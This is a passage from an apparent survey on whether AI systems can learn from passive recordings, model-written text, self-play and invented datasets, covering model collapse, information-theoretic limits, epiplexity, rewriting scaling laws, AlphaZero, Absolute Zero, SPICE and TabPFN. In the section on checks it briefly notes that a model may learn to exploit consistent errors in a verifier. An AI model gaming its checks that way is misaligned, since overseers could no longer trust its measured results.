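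This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the program can intervene when people use it. A program trained on accounts of price experiments on a thousand other roads would change North's price and watch South's. It would still need about ten days on this road to find out who copies whom. Passive training therefore lets a program learn the strategy without experimenting, but answering a new question still requires an experiment.

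The argument also assumes that the recordings include the process of experimenting and that the situation is fairly simple. The paper leaves open whether agents could learn causal strategies this way in practice without its simplifying assumptions. It does not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and it predicts that systems with some active training will be more robust.

### Grounding without a body

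Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence requires grounding, a consistent connection between symbols and things outside them, but not a body. Some philosophers and roboticists think that a system does need a body to understand the world. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that a program without a body can have all four if it can act in an environment with consistent rules and observe the results. As an example, they imagine a language model that earns money online by selling software, tracks which methods work, and asks a cooperative person to handle bank transfers and identity checks.

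They make an exception for prediction, which they say needs no grounding, and cite the success of language models trained on text alone. Prediction still depends on the environment, because these models get their text from people. The exception also covers only predicting signals like those in the recordings. In the petrol-station example, a model could predict ordinary prices perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of changing one.

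Ma and Narayanan's conclusion that intelligence needs grounding depends heavily on their definition of intelligence. The definition includes causal understanding and learning from experience, so a system that only predicts cannot qualify, however well it predicts. Their claim that a program without interaction cannot generalize beyond its training is also too strong, given Lampinen and colleagues' results. They are more cautious about the physical world, saying that a system could in theory learn how objects behave from images and sound, but that experience through a body may be the only practical way. V-JEPA 2's success with so little robot data is some evidence that a system can learn more from video than they expect.

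Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make a different claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), about how AI could surpass people. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to exceed them in many important fields, because new theorems and scientific discoveries are not yet in any human data. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

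Silver and Sutton also want the feedback to come from the consequences of the system's actions. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before its effects are known, the assistant cannot learn to give better advice than the expert can recognize, but it can if its reward depends on the user's heart rate and sleep. People can still provide this feedback, for instance by reporting whether a cake tasted good. Experience in this sense includes contact with people and does not require a body, so Silver and Sutton are closer to Ma and Narayanan than to those who think a body is necessary.

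They argue mainly from history. An AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained nature by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's laws. They say that people needed experiments to get beyond each way of thinking, and that an agent without contact with reality will become an "echo chamber" of what people already know.

A record can contain evidence for a theory before anyone thinks of the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, so a stronger reasoner might have arrived at general relativity well before 1915 without new observations. But general relativity also predicted how much the sun bends starlight, and astronomers had to photograph stars during the 1919 eclipse to test that prediction.

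## Whether text written by models can replace data from the world

A language model can generate text for as long as someone pays for the computing power, while the supply of web text grows by only a few per cent a year. If models could learn as much from their own text as from text written by people, a developer with enough processors would need no more data from the world. A theorem from information theory seems to rule this out, yet developers train models on model-written text, and the models often improve.

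### A loop with nothing coming in

The data processing inequality, which also limits how well a model can guess what a user wants, applies to training as well. Let X be the part of the world that matters for a task, D the data recorded from it, and Z the model trained on D. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive the limit by splitting the same quantity in two ways:

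I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

If a model Z is trained using only data D and random numbers unrelated to X, it adds no information about X beyond what D contains, so I(X; Z | D) = 0. It follows that I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). The subtracted term is never negative, so the model cannot contain more information about X than the data did.

If a model Z₁ writes a corpus and a successor Z₂ trains on that corpus alone, then by the same reasoning I(X; Z₂) is at most I(X; Z₁), and so on for every later generation. In the earlier example of a rule hidden among 1,048,576, a learner still has 1,024 possible rules left after ten answers. It can pick one of them and write a million answers that fit it, but a successor trained on those answers has only one chance in 1,024 of learning the right rule. If the successor assumes the answers are correct, it will also be far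 too confident.

The argument requires that no signal connected with X enters the loop after the start and that the successor learns only from the model-written text. If the developer also gives the successor the original data, the limit becomes I(X; D), the information that data carries about X. The successor can then learn things that the first model missed.

Even when both conditions hold, the inequality allows each generation of models to retain just as much information about the world as the one before, so it does not imply that models get worse. Li and colleagues describe collapse as the expected result of a closed loop, but that conclusion also depends on finite samples and training errors.

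### Why copies of copies degrade

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each generation of models trains on the output of the previous one, rare patterns disappear, errors build up, and the models eventually produce distorted or repetitive output. They called this model collapse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the real data and adding model-written text to it can prevent the decline.

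In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) analyse a simple case in which a model R trains on unlimited text from its predecessor Q. R's expected loss is H(Q) + KL(Q‖R), which is lowest when R equals Q. Perfect training would therefore make R a copy of Q, because the training objective does not favour a better model over an identical one.

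The copy is worse when the sample is limited. Suppose each generation draws N examples from the previous one and adopts their frequencies. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two random draws differ. On average, this probability is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation, so with a thousand examples each time, about 37% of the original diversity remains after a thousand generations. A rare pattern that is missing from one sample cannot reappear in later ones. This calculation covers pure resampling, and training a neural network adds further errors.

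Mixing in real data stops the decline, and the share of real data can be small. Let α be the share of the true distribution in the mix at each step. Ignoring sampling noise, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 steps, although by then real data make up only about 1% of the mix. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. In general, the error disappears only if the shares add up to infinity. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the stronger claim that the share of real data must stay above some fixed minimum.

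They assume that the real data represent the truth at every step. If a developer keeps adding the same stored corpus, the models don't collapse, but they converge on that corpus, including its gaps.

### Letting a check in

Most successful training on model-written text also uses some signal from outside the model. Li and colleagues add this signal, S, to the inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

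The last term is the information S carries about X beyond what the data already contain. For the learner with 1,024 rules left, S could be a person who knows the right rule and marks the learner's answers. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to identify the rule, even though the learner wrote every answer itself.

Two common methods use such a signal. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program discards the ones that fail a check, and the model trains on the rest. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the result of the check directly raises or lowers the probability of each answer. DeepSeek used the second method for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. Li and colleagues cite R1 among their main examples, and also cite geometry and theorem-proving systems that train on machine-written proofs.

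The check has to stay independent of the model. Random mistakes in a check tend to cancel out, but consistent ones accumulate, and a model may learn to exploit them. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts about whether replies met a user's requirements. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. This shows how a loop can drift when nothing outside it corrects the standard, though the inequality does not explain why the judge became stricter rather than more lenient. The work is unpublished, and Li and colleagues give no figures for it.

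Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that runs without people from one that has no contact with anything outside itself. A laboratory robot could propose and test chemical reactions for years without human help, and it could still learn from the reactions where it was wrong. They consider the hardest case to be open-ended research, where nobody has fixed the criteria in advance and the system has to improve its own tests. Models have made proposals easy to produce, so the difficulty shifts to finding out which ones are right.

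### Fifteen rounds without an answer key

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, studied a loop with no such check. In their method, R-Zero, one model writes mathematics questions and another answers each of them several times. The most frequent answer counts as correct. The question writer is rewarded most when about half of the answers agree, which keeps the questions moderately difficult. Wang and colleagues ran the loop for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on separate problems with known answers. Accuracy rose until round 4, levelled off, and began to decline in round 9.

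The early rise shows that a loop can improve a model without anyone marking its answers, probably because a majority vote is more reliable than a single attempt when the model is usually right. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent attempts is right 73% of the time, so training on the majority answer helps. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and training reinforces the error.

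To detect the turning point, Wang and colleagues fit a small language model to each round's questions and answers. They then measure how much higher its average loss is on the next round's text. If the small model fits exactly, this "learnable information gain" is

KL(p_new‖p_old) + H(p_new) − H(p_old),

where p_old and p_new are the distributions of text in the two rounds. In the 15-round run the gain fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Their rule is to stop training once it stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. They report the same pattern for five other methods.

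This is a useful warning signal, but it doesn't bound how much a model can improve. It measures whether the new text is unfamiliar, regardless of its accuracy, so a round of random characters would score very high. The gain can also be zero even when the text has changed, because a loss of diversity can offset the divergence.

### What a learner with limited computing power can gain

Proof checkers pose a problem for Li and colleagues' criterion. If a model's training data include the checker's complete code, the data determine the verdict on any proof, so I(X; S | D) is zero and the criterion allows no gain. But a model can get better at proving theorems by trying proofs and running the checker. The criterion misses this gain because Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for the computation needed to work out what the data imply.

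Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that includes it. They accept the data processing inequality but point out that it describes an observer with unlimited computing power, to whom every consequence of the data is already available. For a real learner, they consider all programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T and choose the program P that minimizes

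|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is its expected loss on the whole dataset. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which is the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. That program's expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is what still looks random to the learner.

A pseudorandom generator shows how far time-bounded entropy can differ from Shannon entropy. Such a program might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. But if the generator is secure, no practical predictor can do noticeably better than guessing, so the computation has raised the time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to close to a million. The epiplexity is close to zero,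 because a practical learner could find no pattern in the output.

Cellular automata can also produce learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 black or white cells and updated each row 48 times by a fixed rule. They trained language models on 100 million tokens of these examples to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | New colour of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
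|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own, reversed if at least one neighbour is black | Medium | High |

The first row and the rule determine the last row exactly, so all three tasks are trivial with unlimited computing power. The trained models learned Rule 15 quickly, since it only moves the pattern sideways, but made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, the loss kept falling as compute increased. This rule produces small shapes that travel and collide, so a model that cannot run all 48 steps can still learn how the shapes behave.

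In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied Rule 30 four times to a row of 32 random cells and had a model predict the result with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. The model's loss fell to h bits. The compute needed to reach this level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model tried all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells and eliminated those that did not fit. The model thus learned to make inferences, a skill that the program that generated the data neither needed nor had. But more compute did not bring the loss below h bits, because the hidden cells were random and nothing else in the input revealed them.

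Epiplexity does not measure whether a structure is useful for a particular task, and it is hard to estimate. The simpler of the two estimation methods takes the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. It typically gives values several times higher than the stricter method, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

The theory also contains its own limit. For text that follows a Chinchilla-type scaling law, with a data term (D/D₀)^(−β), Finzi and colleagues find that with unlimited compute the epiplexity approaches

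β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

If β is 0.4, ten times as much data raises this ceiling about fourfold. With the data fixed, more compute brings the learner closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it.

### Using what the data contain

Zenil and colleagues give a simple example of how the inequality and the gains from computation fit together. A list has n places, and a single mark stands in one of them at random. The whole list reveals the position completely, which is worth log₂ n bits. A learner that has time to inspect only b places gets, on average,

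log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits. For a list of 1,024 places, inspecting half of them yields 5.5 of the 10 bits. More compute lets the learner inspect the rest, but the list never contained more than 10 bits.

If one page gives a train's departure time as 9:40 and another gives the journey time as 85 minutes, a model can write that the train arrives at 11:05. Training on that sentence may help a later model that would not have combined the two pages itself. Neither page shows whether yesterday's train was late, so a model can only guess without data from somebody who watched the train or recorded its arrival.

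Supporters of synthetic data are therefore right that computation can improve a model without new observations, though it cannot supply missing facts, as sceptics point out. The two sides can still disagree about how much usable information today's models fail to extract from their training text. Experiments with rewritten text give a partial answer.

### Rewriting with a well-read model

Developers now commonly ask a model to rewrite web pages, for example as encyclopedia articles or textbook lessons, and include the results in training data. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a scaling law to this practice:

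L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of different natural tokens available. F is a penalty for repeating natural text, based on the one that Lovelace and colleagues proposed. It is zero when there is enough natural text to avoid repetition:

F = P(1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1).

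The irreducible loss now depends on the rewrite share:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R).

The λₙ term represents the harm from removing natural text, and the λₛ term represents the benefit of adding rewrites. The formula is based on the idea that natural text covers some of the test material better than rewrites do, and rewrites cover the rest better. E(R) therefore includes any mismatch between training and test text as well as entropy.

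SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrote pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. Roberts and colleagues trained models on data with eleven different shares of rewrites and counted the compute for generating the rewrites as part of the budget. They tested the models on Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text that includes Wikipedia, social media and program code.

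The best share rose from under 10% at a budget of 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. To check the forecast for the larger budget, four models with 22 billion parameters were trained on shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The model with 32% did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of a forecast based on budgets at least 33 times smaller. This supports the formula, although the four runs cannot show whether a share such as 20% or 40% would have done slightly better.

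The increase occurs because generating a rewritten token takes less compute relative to training on it as models grow, not because rewrites become more valuable to larger models. In the formula, irreducible loss is lowest at a share of about 33%, whatever the budget. By the published fit, the best model for 10^19 operations has about 550 million parameters, and generating a rewritten token takes twice as much compute as training that model on it. For the model with 22 billion parameters, generating the token adds about 5% to the compute needed to train on it.

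| Test text | Loss with no rewrites | Loss with 32% rewrites | SmolLM2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Scientific papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| Posts on Gab, a social network | 1.719 | 1.579 | 1.587 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

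The model trained with rewrites had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. This shows that a model can outperform the rewriter it learns from. But the model trained without rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six of the sources. The rewrites added four more, each by a margin of 0.008 bits per byte or less.

This experiment also cannot show that a model can learn without outside data, because SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as the new model. These included large collections of code and mathematics, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. Code alone accounts for a third of the average improvement, while the loss on ordinary web pages hardly changed. For tests of mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from SmolLM2's training data, through the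 rewrites.

Qin and colleagues projected that paraphrases would stop helping at around 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this. The model clearly benefited from rewrites, but mostly on kinds of text that were scarce in the natural data, so the result doesn't show whether paraphrases help a large model predict more of the kind of text that was paraphrased.

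### Rewriting with a model that has read nothing else

Roberts and colleagues then removed most of the outside knowledge. They trained a rewriter for a single pass on a seed of 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They then trained a second model with the same number of parameters on a mix of the seed and new rewrites of it, using more compute than they had used to train the rewriter. They did this for four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters.

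This is a much cleaner test because almost all of the rewriter's training text came from the same 5 billion tokens, but stronger models still had some influence. A model trained only to continue web pages does not follow instructions, so the researchers trained it further on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. Those tokens equal only 0.14% of the seed, but they are examples of what good rewrites look like. The researchers also used two strong models to choose the best version of each rewriter.

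At every model size, the best mix of natural text and rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone. The results at 3 billion parameters show why both kinds of text were needed. In that comparison, the compute budget would have been enough for 24 passes over the seed text.

| Training text | Loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Seed only, all 24 passes | 1.512 |
| Seed only, at the best point of the same run | 1.241 |
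| Rewrites only | 1.264 |
| 71% rewrites | about 1.165 |

The model trained only on the seed overfitted badly. Training on rewrites alone avoided this but did slightly worse than the seed-only run at its best point. The best mix contained about 24 billion tokens of natural text, or nearly five passes over the seed, and 58 billion tokens of rewrites. As the budget grew from 3 passes to 24, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71%, because a larger budget means more repetition and rewrites provide other text to train on. This reason differs from the one in the SmolLM2 experiment.

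This gain is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a single pass leaves much of the information in the seed unused, and rewriting the content gives the later model another chance to learn it. The formula from the SmolLM2 experiment gives a rough estimate of the gain. At a loss of 1.165 with no rewrites, it implies that a model of this size would need about 33 billion fresh tokens to do as well, or six to seven times the seed. The estimate combines two separate experiments, and a 1% error in the predicted loss would change it by about a third.

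The comparison may also overstate the benefit of rewriting. Roberts and colleagues chose their training settings on a small model and scaled them up, without separate tuning for repeated text. Kim and colleagues had shown that stronger weight decay can substantially reduce overfitting when text is repeated, so a better-tuned model trained only on the seed might close part of the gap.

Outside knowledge can also enter through the final stage of the rewriter's training. When Roberts and colleagues replaced the GLM-5.2 examples with the longer procedure that had turned SmolLM2 into an assistant, the later model's loss fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average. Two of the 16 sources, one of them program code, accounted for 80% of the drop, and the loss rose on eight. The additional examples may have supplied material that the seed lacked. A larger rewriter trained on the same seed helped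 little. When a 3-billion-parameter rewriter wrote text for a 1-billion-parameter model, the best mixes closed at most 22% of the gap between models of those two sizes.

The benefit of rewriting varied by task. Mixes with rewrites did better than the seed alone at every budget on mathematics and code, but on general question answering, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with the seed alone until the budget exceeded six passes.

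Other studies support this, according to Roberts and colleagues' summary. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text generator only on the corpus it was meant to extend, and a model with 3 billion parameters still benefited from the generated text. Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models and found that mixes of natural and paraphrased text worked best when about 30% was paraphrased, while paraphrases alone did worse than natural text. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from using models larger than about 3 billion parameters to rewrite text.

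### Whether the gains level off

When natural text is plentiful, the fitted loss approaches about 0.81 bits per byte without rewrites and 0.72 with the best share of SmolLM2's rewrites. These limits come from the constant built into the formula, and the largest models were still about 0.26 bits above them. The fit also implies that beyond some compute budget, no amount of natural text alone could match the mix. One version of the fit puts that budget at 3.6 × 10^26 operations and another at 1.75 × 10^24, about two hundred times lower, so the formula gives little guidance about its size.

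With the 5-billion-token seed, the limit seems much closer. Between budgets of 21 and 24 passes, the best measured loss of the 3-billion-parameter model fell only from about 1.169 to 1.165. With the published constants for that model, the formula gives a best loss of about 1.16 at 18, 24 and 48 passes, which implies that doubling the largest budget would bring no gain. The typical error of the fit is 0.015 bits, larger than these differences, so the curve could still be falling slowly.

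Zeyu Qin and colleagues (2025) reported a similar plateau for synthetic mathematics text, at around 300 billion tokens, even though the model that wrote the text had 123 billion parameters. Better rewriting methods might produce larger gains from the same pages before performance levels off.

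## Training on self-play, simulators and invented data

The models in the previous section that wrote training text had all learned from people's writing first. Some other systems have learned without any recorded examples of their subject, and they are the strongest evidence that computation can replace data. Game-playing programs learned by playing against themselves, and some models that fill in tables or forecast time series trained on datasets that a program generated.

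### AlphaZero's loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which applies the same learning method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, its forecast of the result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network starts with random parameters, and training repeats four steps.

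- Before each move, the program explores 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has rarely tried.
- It chooses a move with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it. The same network plays both sides.
- When the game ends, the program uses the rules to score the result z as −1, 0 or +1.
- It adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖², where π is the share of the search spent on each move and c is a small constant that discourages large parameters.

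The first term brings the forecast closer to the actual result, and the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Suppose the network favours a queen move that lets the opponent give checkmate. The search plays out the reply, reaches checkmate and shifts to other moves. Training on the search's choices then lowers the probability the network gives the queen move, so the next search starts from better guesses.

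In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. By the end of training, it had played 44 million games against itself. It then played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing 72, even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

Silver and colleagues list all the game-specific knowledge they gave the program. The most important item is a perfect copy of the rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move, recognize the end of a game and score it. The rules also determine how the network represents positions and moves. The minor items are the board's grid layout, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. They used Stockfish only to measure the program's strength.

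The rules are therefore AlphaZero's whole environment. They also determine the best move in every position, so a computer with unlimited power could work out perfect play without a single practice game. In its 44 million games, AlphaZero used computation to learn what the rules already implied. Scaling worked so well here because AlphaZero could calculate everything it lacked at the start.

The rules still had to come from outside the system. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind used AlphaZero to study variants of chess, such as one without castling, and they had to give it the rules of each variant and train it again. Although the same method works for different games, what a network learns from one does not carry over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

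DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searched without a copy of the rules. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play by learning from its own games to predict the consequences of moves. A separate program still ran those games, listed the legal moves before each search and reported the winner, so MuZero got the rules through play instead of from its programmers. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that MuZero needs access to the environment only when it makes an actual move.

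An inexact model of the environment also limited the benefit of extra computation. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari games, the improvement levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, only twice the number used in training. The MuZero paper suggests that this is because the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

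### Problems that a language model sets itself

Most subjects have no fixed opponent or final score. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes programming problems for itself and solves them, and the programming language Python supplies the correct answers. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program reverses a list and drops the first item, the input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. The system can make three kinds of task from these three parts.

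- In deduction, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works. Here [1, 2, 9] would also count as correct, because Python runs the program on the model's answer and compares the outputs.
- In induction, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also handles pairs it has not seen.

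Before accepting a problem, the system runs the program to check that it works and that it gives the same output twice. The model earns a reward for each correct answer. It also earns a reward for each problem it proposes, equal to 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it. A problem solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75, but a problem that the model always or never solves earns nothing. The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

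Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on nine public tests of code and mathematics. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter code model from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size trained on problems written by people scored 48.6, but it had started from the general version of Qwen2.5 rather than the code version. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started from the general version. Among models that started from the code version, it did beat those trained on curated problems.

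"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. Qwen2.5 had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens of text, and the results suggest that self-play relied heavily on that earlier training. The code version of the model began with a lower mathematics score than the general version but ended with a higher one. Gains grew with the size of the code model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, gained only 3.2 points.

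Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the loop to find out which mattered. The score fell from 46.8 to 43.3 when they trained on deduction alone, and to 43.8 when they left earlier problems out of the proposer's prompt. A model trained only to solve problems, not to propose them, still scored 45.4, gaining 5.6 of the full method's 7 points. All of these experiments kept Python in place, so they do not show how much its checks contributed.

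Correct verdicts may not explain the whole gain. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 at random, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. Training can thus bring out abilities that a Qwen model already has, even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Running Absolute Zero with random verdicts would show how much of its gain comes from this effect.

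### Giving the questioner something to read

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a source outside the model. The proposer takes a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The same model then has to answer the question without access to the passage. This helps with two weaknesses of a closed loop. A model that generates its own answers can reinforce its own mistakes, and a proposer that has only the solver's information has trouble producing new questions.

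The questioner's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts per question, the reward is 1.0 for four correct answers, 0.82 for two, 0.37 for one and 0.04 for zero. So as the solver improves, the questioner has to write harder questions to keep its reward high. By the end of training, an early version of the solver's success rate on the questions had fallen from 55% to 35%.

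Liu, Jin and colleagues compared this method with Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the loop from the previous section in which a majority vote decides the answer. They also trained models on questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B questioner | SPICE |
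|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best in every row. In a separate comparison on the smaller Qwen3 model, it scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. By that measure, the model gained about 5 points from self-play alone and another 3 from the documents.

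The choice of documents also affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, the 4-billion-parameter model gained about 13 points in mathematics but only 2 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it gained 4 in mathematics and 9 in general reasoning. Question format could explain part of this, because multiple-choice practice helped more with general reasoning and open questions helped more with mathematics. Still, the pattern suggests that the benefit comes from what the documents contain and not merely from having a text to ask about.

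Absolute Zero's advantage over R-Zero is surprisingly small, between −0.5 and 1.4 points, even though Python's answers are always correct and R-Zero's majority votes can be wrong. Absolute Zero practises only on code, which puts it at a disadvantage on these tests. Exact checking may also matter more in longer runs. In its account of earlier work, SPICE reports that R-Zero began to decline after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of its majority answers fell from 79% to 63%.

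SPICE improved steadily to the end of its 640 training steps. Liu, Jin and colleagues call the web a nearly inexhaustible source of questions, but their run did not test that claim. It drew about 82,000 passages from the 20,000 documents, or about four per document. A much longer run could show whether a model eventually stops learning from a fixed collection.

### What keeps a loop going

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why these loops so often stall. They think each round has to contain more structure that the model can still learn, and they measured this with epiplexity, introduced in the previous section. When they ran a loop like Absolute Zero's, epiplexity fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising. The solver got worse, and the proposer fell back on a few repetitive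 patterns.

They propose three requirements for lasting progress. First, setting and checking problems has to be easier than solving them, and the proposer and checker must improve along with the solver. For instance, a weak proposer can multiply primes to set hard factoring problems whose answers it already knows. Second, the model needs more parameters or more time to think as the problems get richer. Third, the system has to look for outside information that suits its current level, since otherwise it can only rework what its parameters already contain.

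The paper's experiments support its diagnosis better than its remedy. Liu, Qi and colleagues did not build a system that meets all three requirements, and they acknowledge that epiplexity can rise without any improvement on useful tasks. AlphaZero also counts against treating the requirements as universal, because it reached superhuman play with a network of fixed size and without seeking outside information beyond the rules. Its opponent was always as strong as itself, and the rules always gave the correct result. A language model that writes its own exercises has no such guarantee that they will stay difficult and varied.

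### Predictors trained on invented worlds

A different approach is to invent many possible worlds and train a model to infer which kind it is in. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) does this in four steps.

- A program draws a world at random from a prior, which is a distribution over possible worlds chosen by the designers.
- It generates a dataset from that world and hides some of the answers.
- The network receives the rest of the dataset and predicts the hidden answers.
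- The program adjusts the network to lower its loss, then moves on to another world.

Suppose the designers train such a network on millions of invented climates, each following the two-state weather process. In each climate, the probability that a day repeats the previous day's weather is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Laplace's rule from the earlier example then gives the forecasts with the lowest average loss. With enough training, the network would learn to apply this rule without ever receiving a real weather report.

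A system trained on invented climates would still need real weather as input, because without any it could only guess. Its training has taught it how to learn from a few days of weather, but those days have to come from the place whose weather it is predicting.

The prior also has to include something like the real world. If every invented climate had a repeat probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a fully trained network would never predict a repeat with probability above 0.6, however many real days it received. In the 0.9 climate, its average loss would be about 0.80 bits a day, compared with a minimum of 0.469. More invented climates from the same range or a larger network would not close this gap.

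TabPFN applies the method to tables, such as hospital records in which each row is a patient and one column is the diagnosis to predict. Noah Hollmann and colleagues described its second version in *Nature* in 2025. A program invents each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects and computing each variable from its causes with randomly chosen functions and some noise. It then uses some of the variables as columns and one as the answer. TabPFN trained on about 130 million such tables. Given a real table in which some rows have answers, it fills in the missing answers without changing its parameters.

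Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with CatBoost, a leading method that trains on each real table separately, using tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On a scale where 1 is the best result any method achieved on a table and 0 the worst, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752. After four hours of tuning for each method, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. Both methods had the same real rows to learn from, so the result shows that training on invented tables can help a model make much better use of limited real data.

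In *Real-TabPFN* (2025), Anurag Garg and colleagues continued TabPFN's training on a small, selected collection of real tables, which improved its performance on the 29 tables they used for testing. The invented prior must therefore have missed some regularities that real tables share. The original prior also drew on outside knowledge, because its designers knew a good deal about real tables when they decided what kinds to invent.

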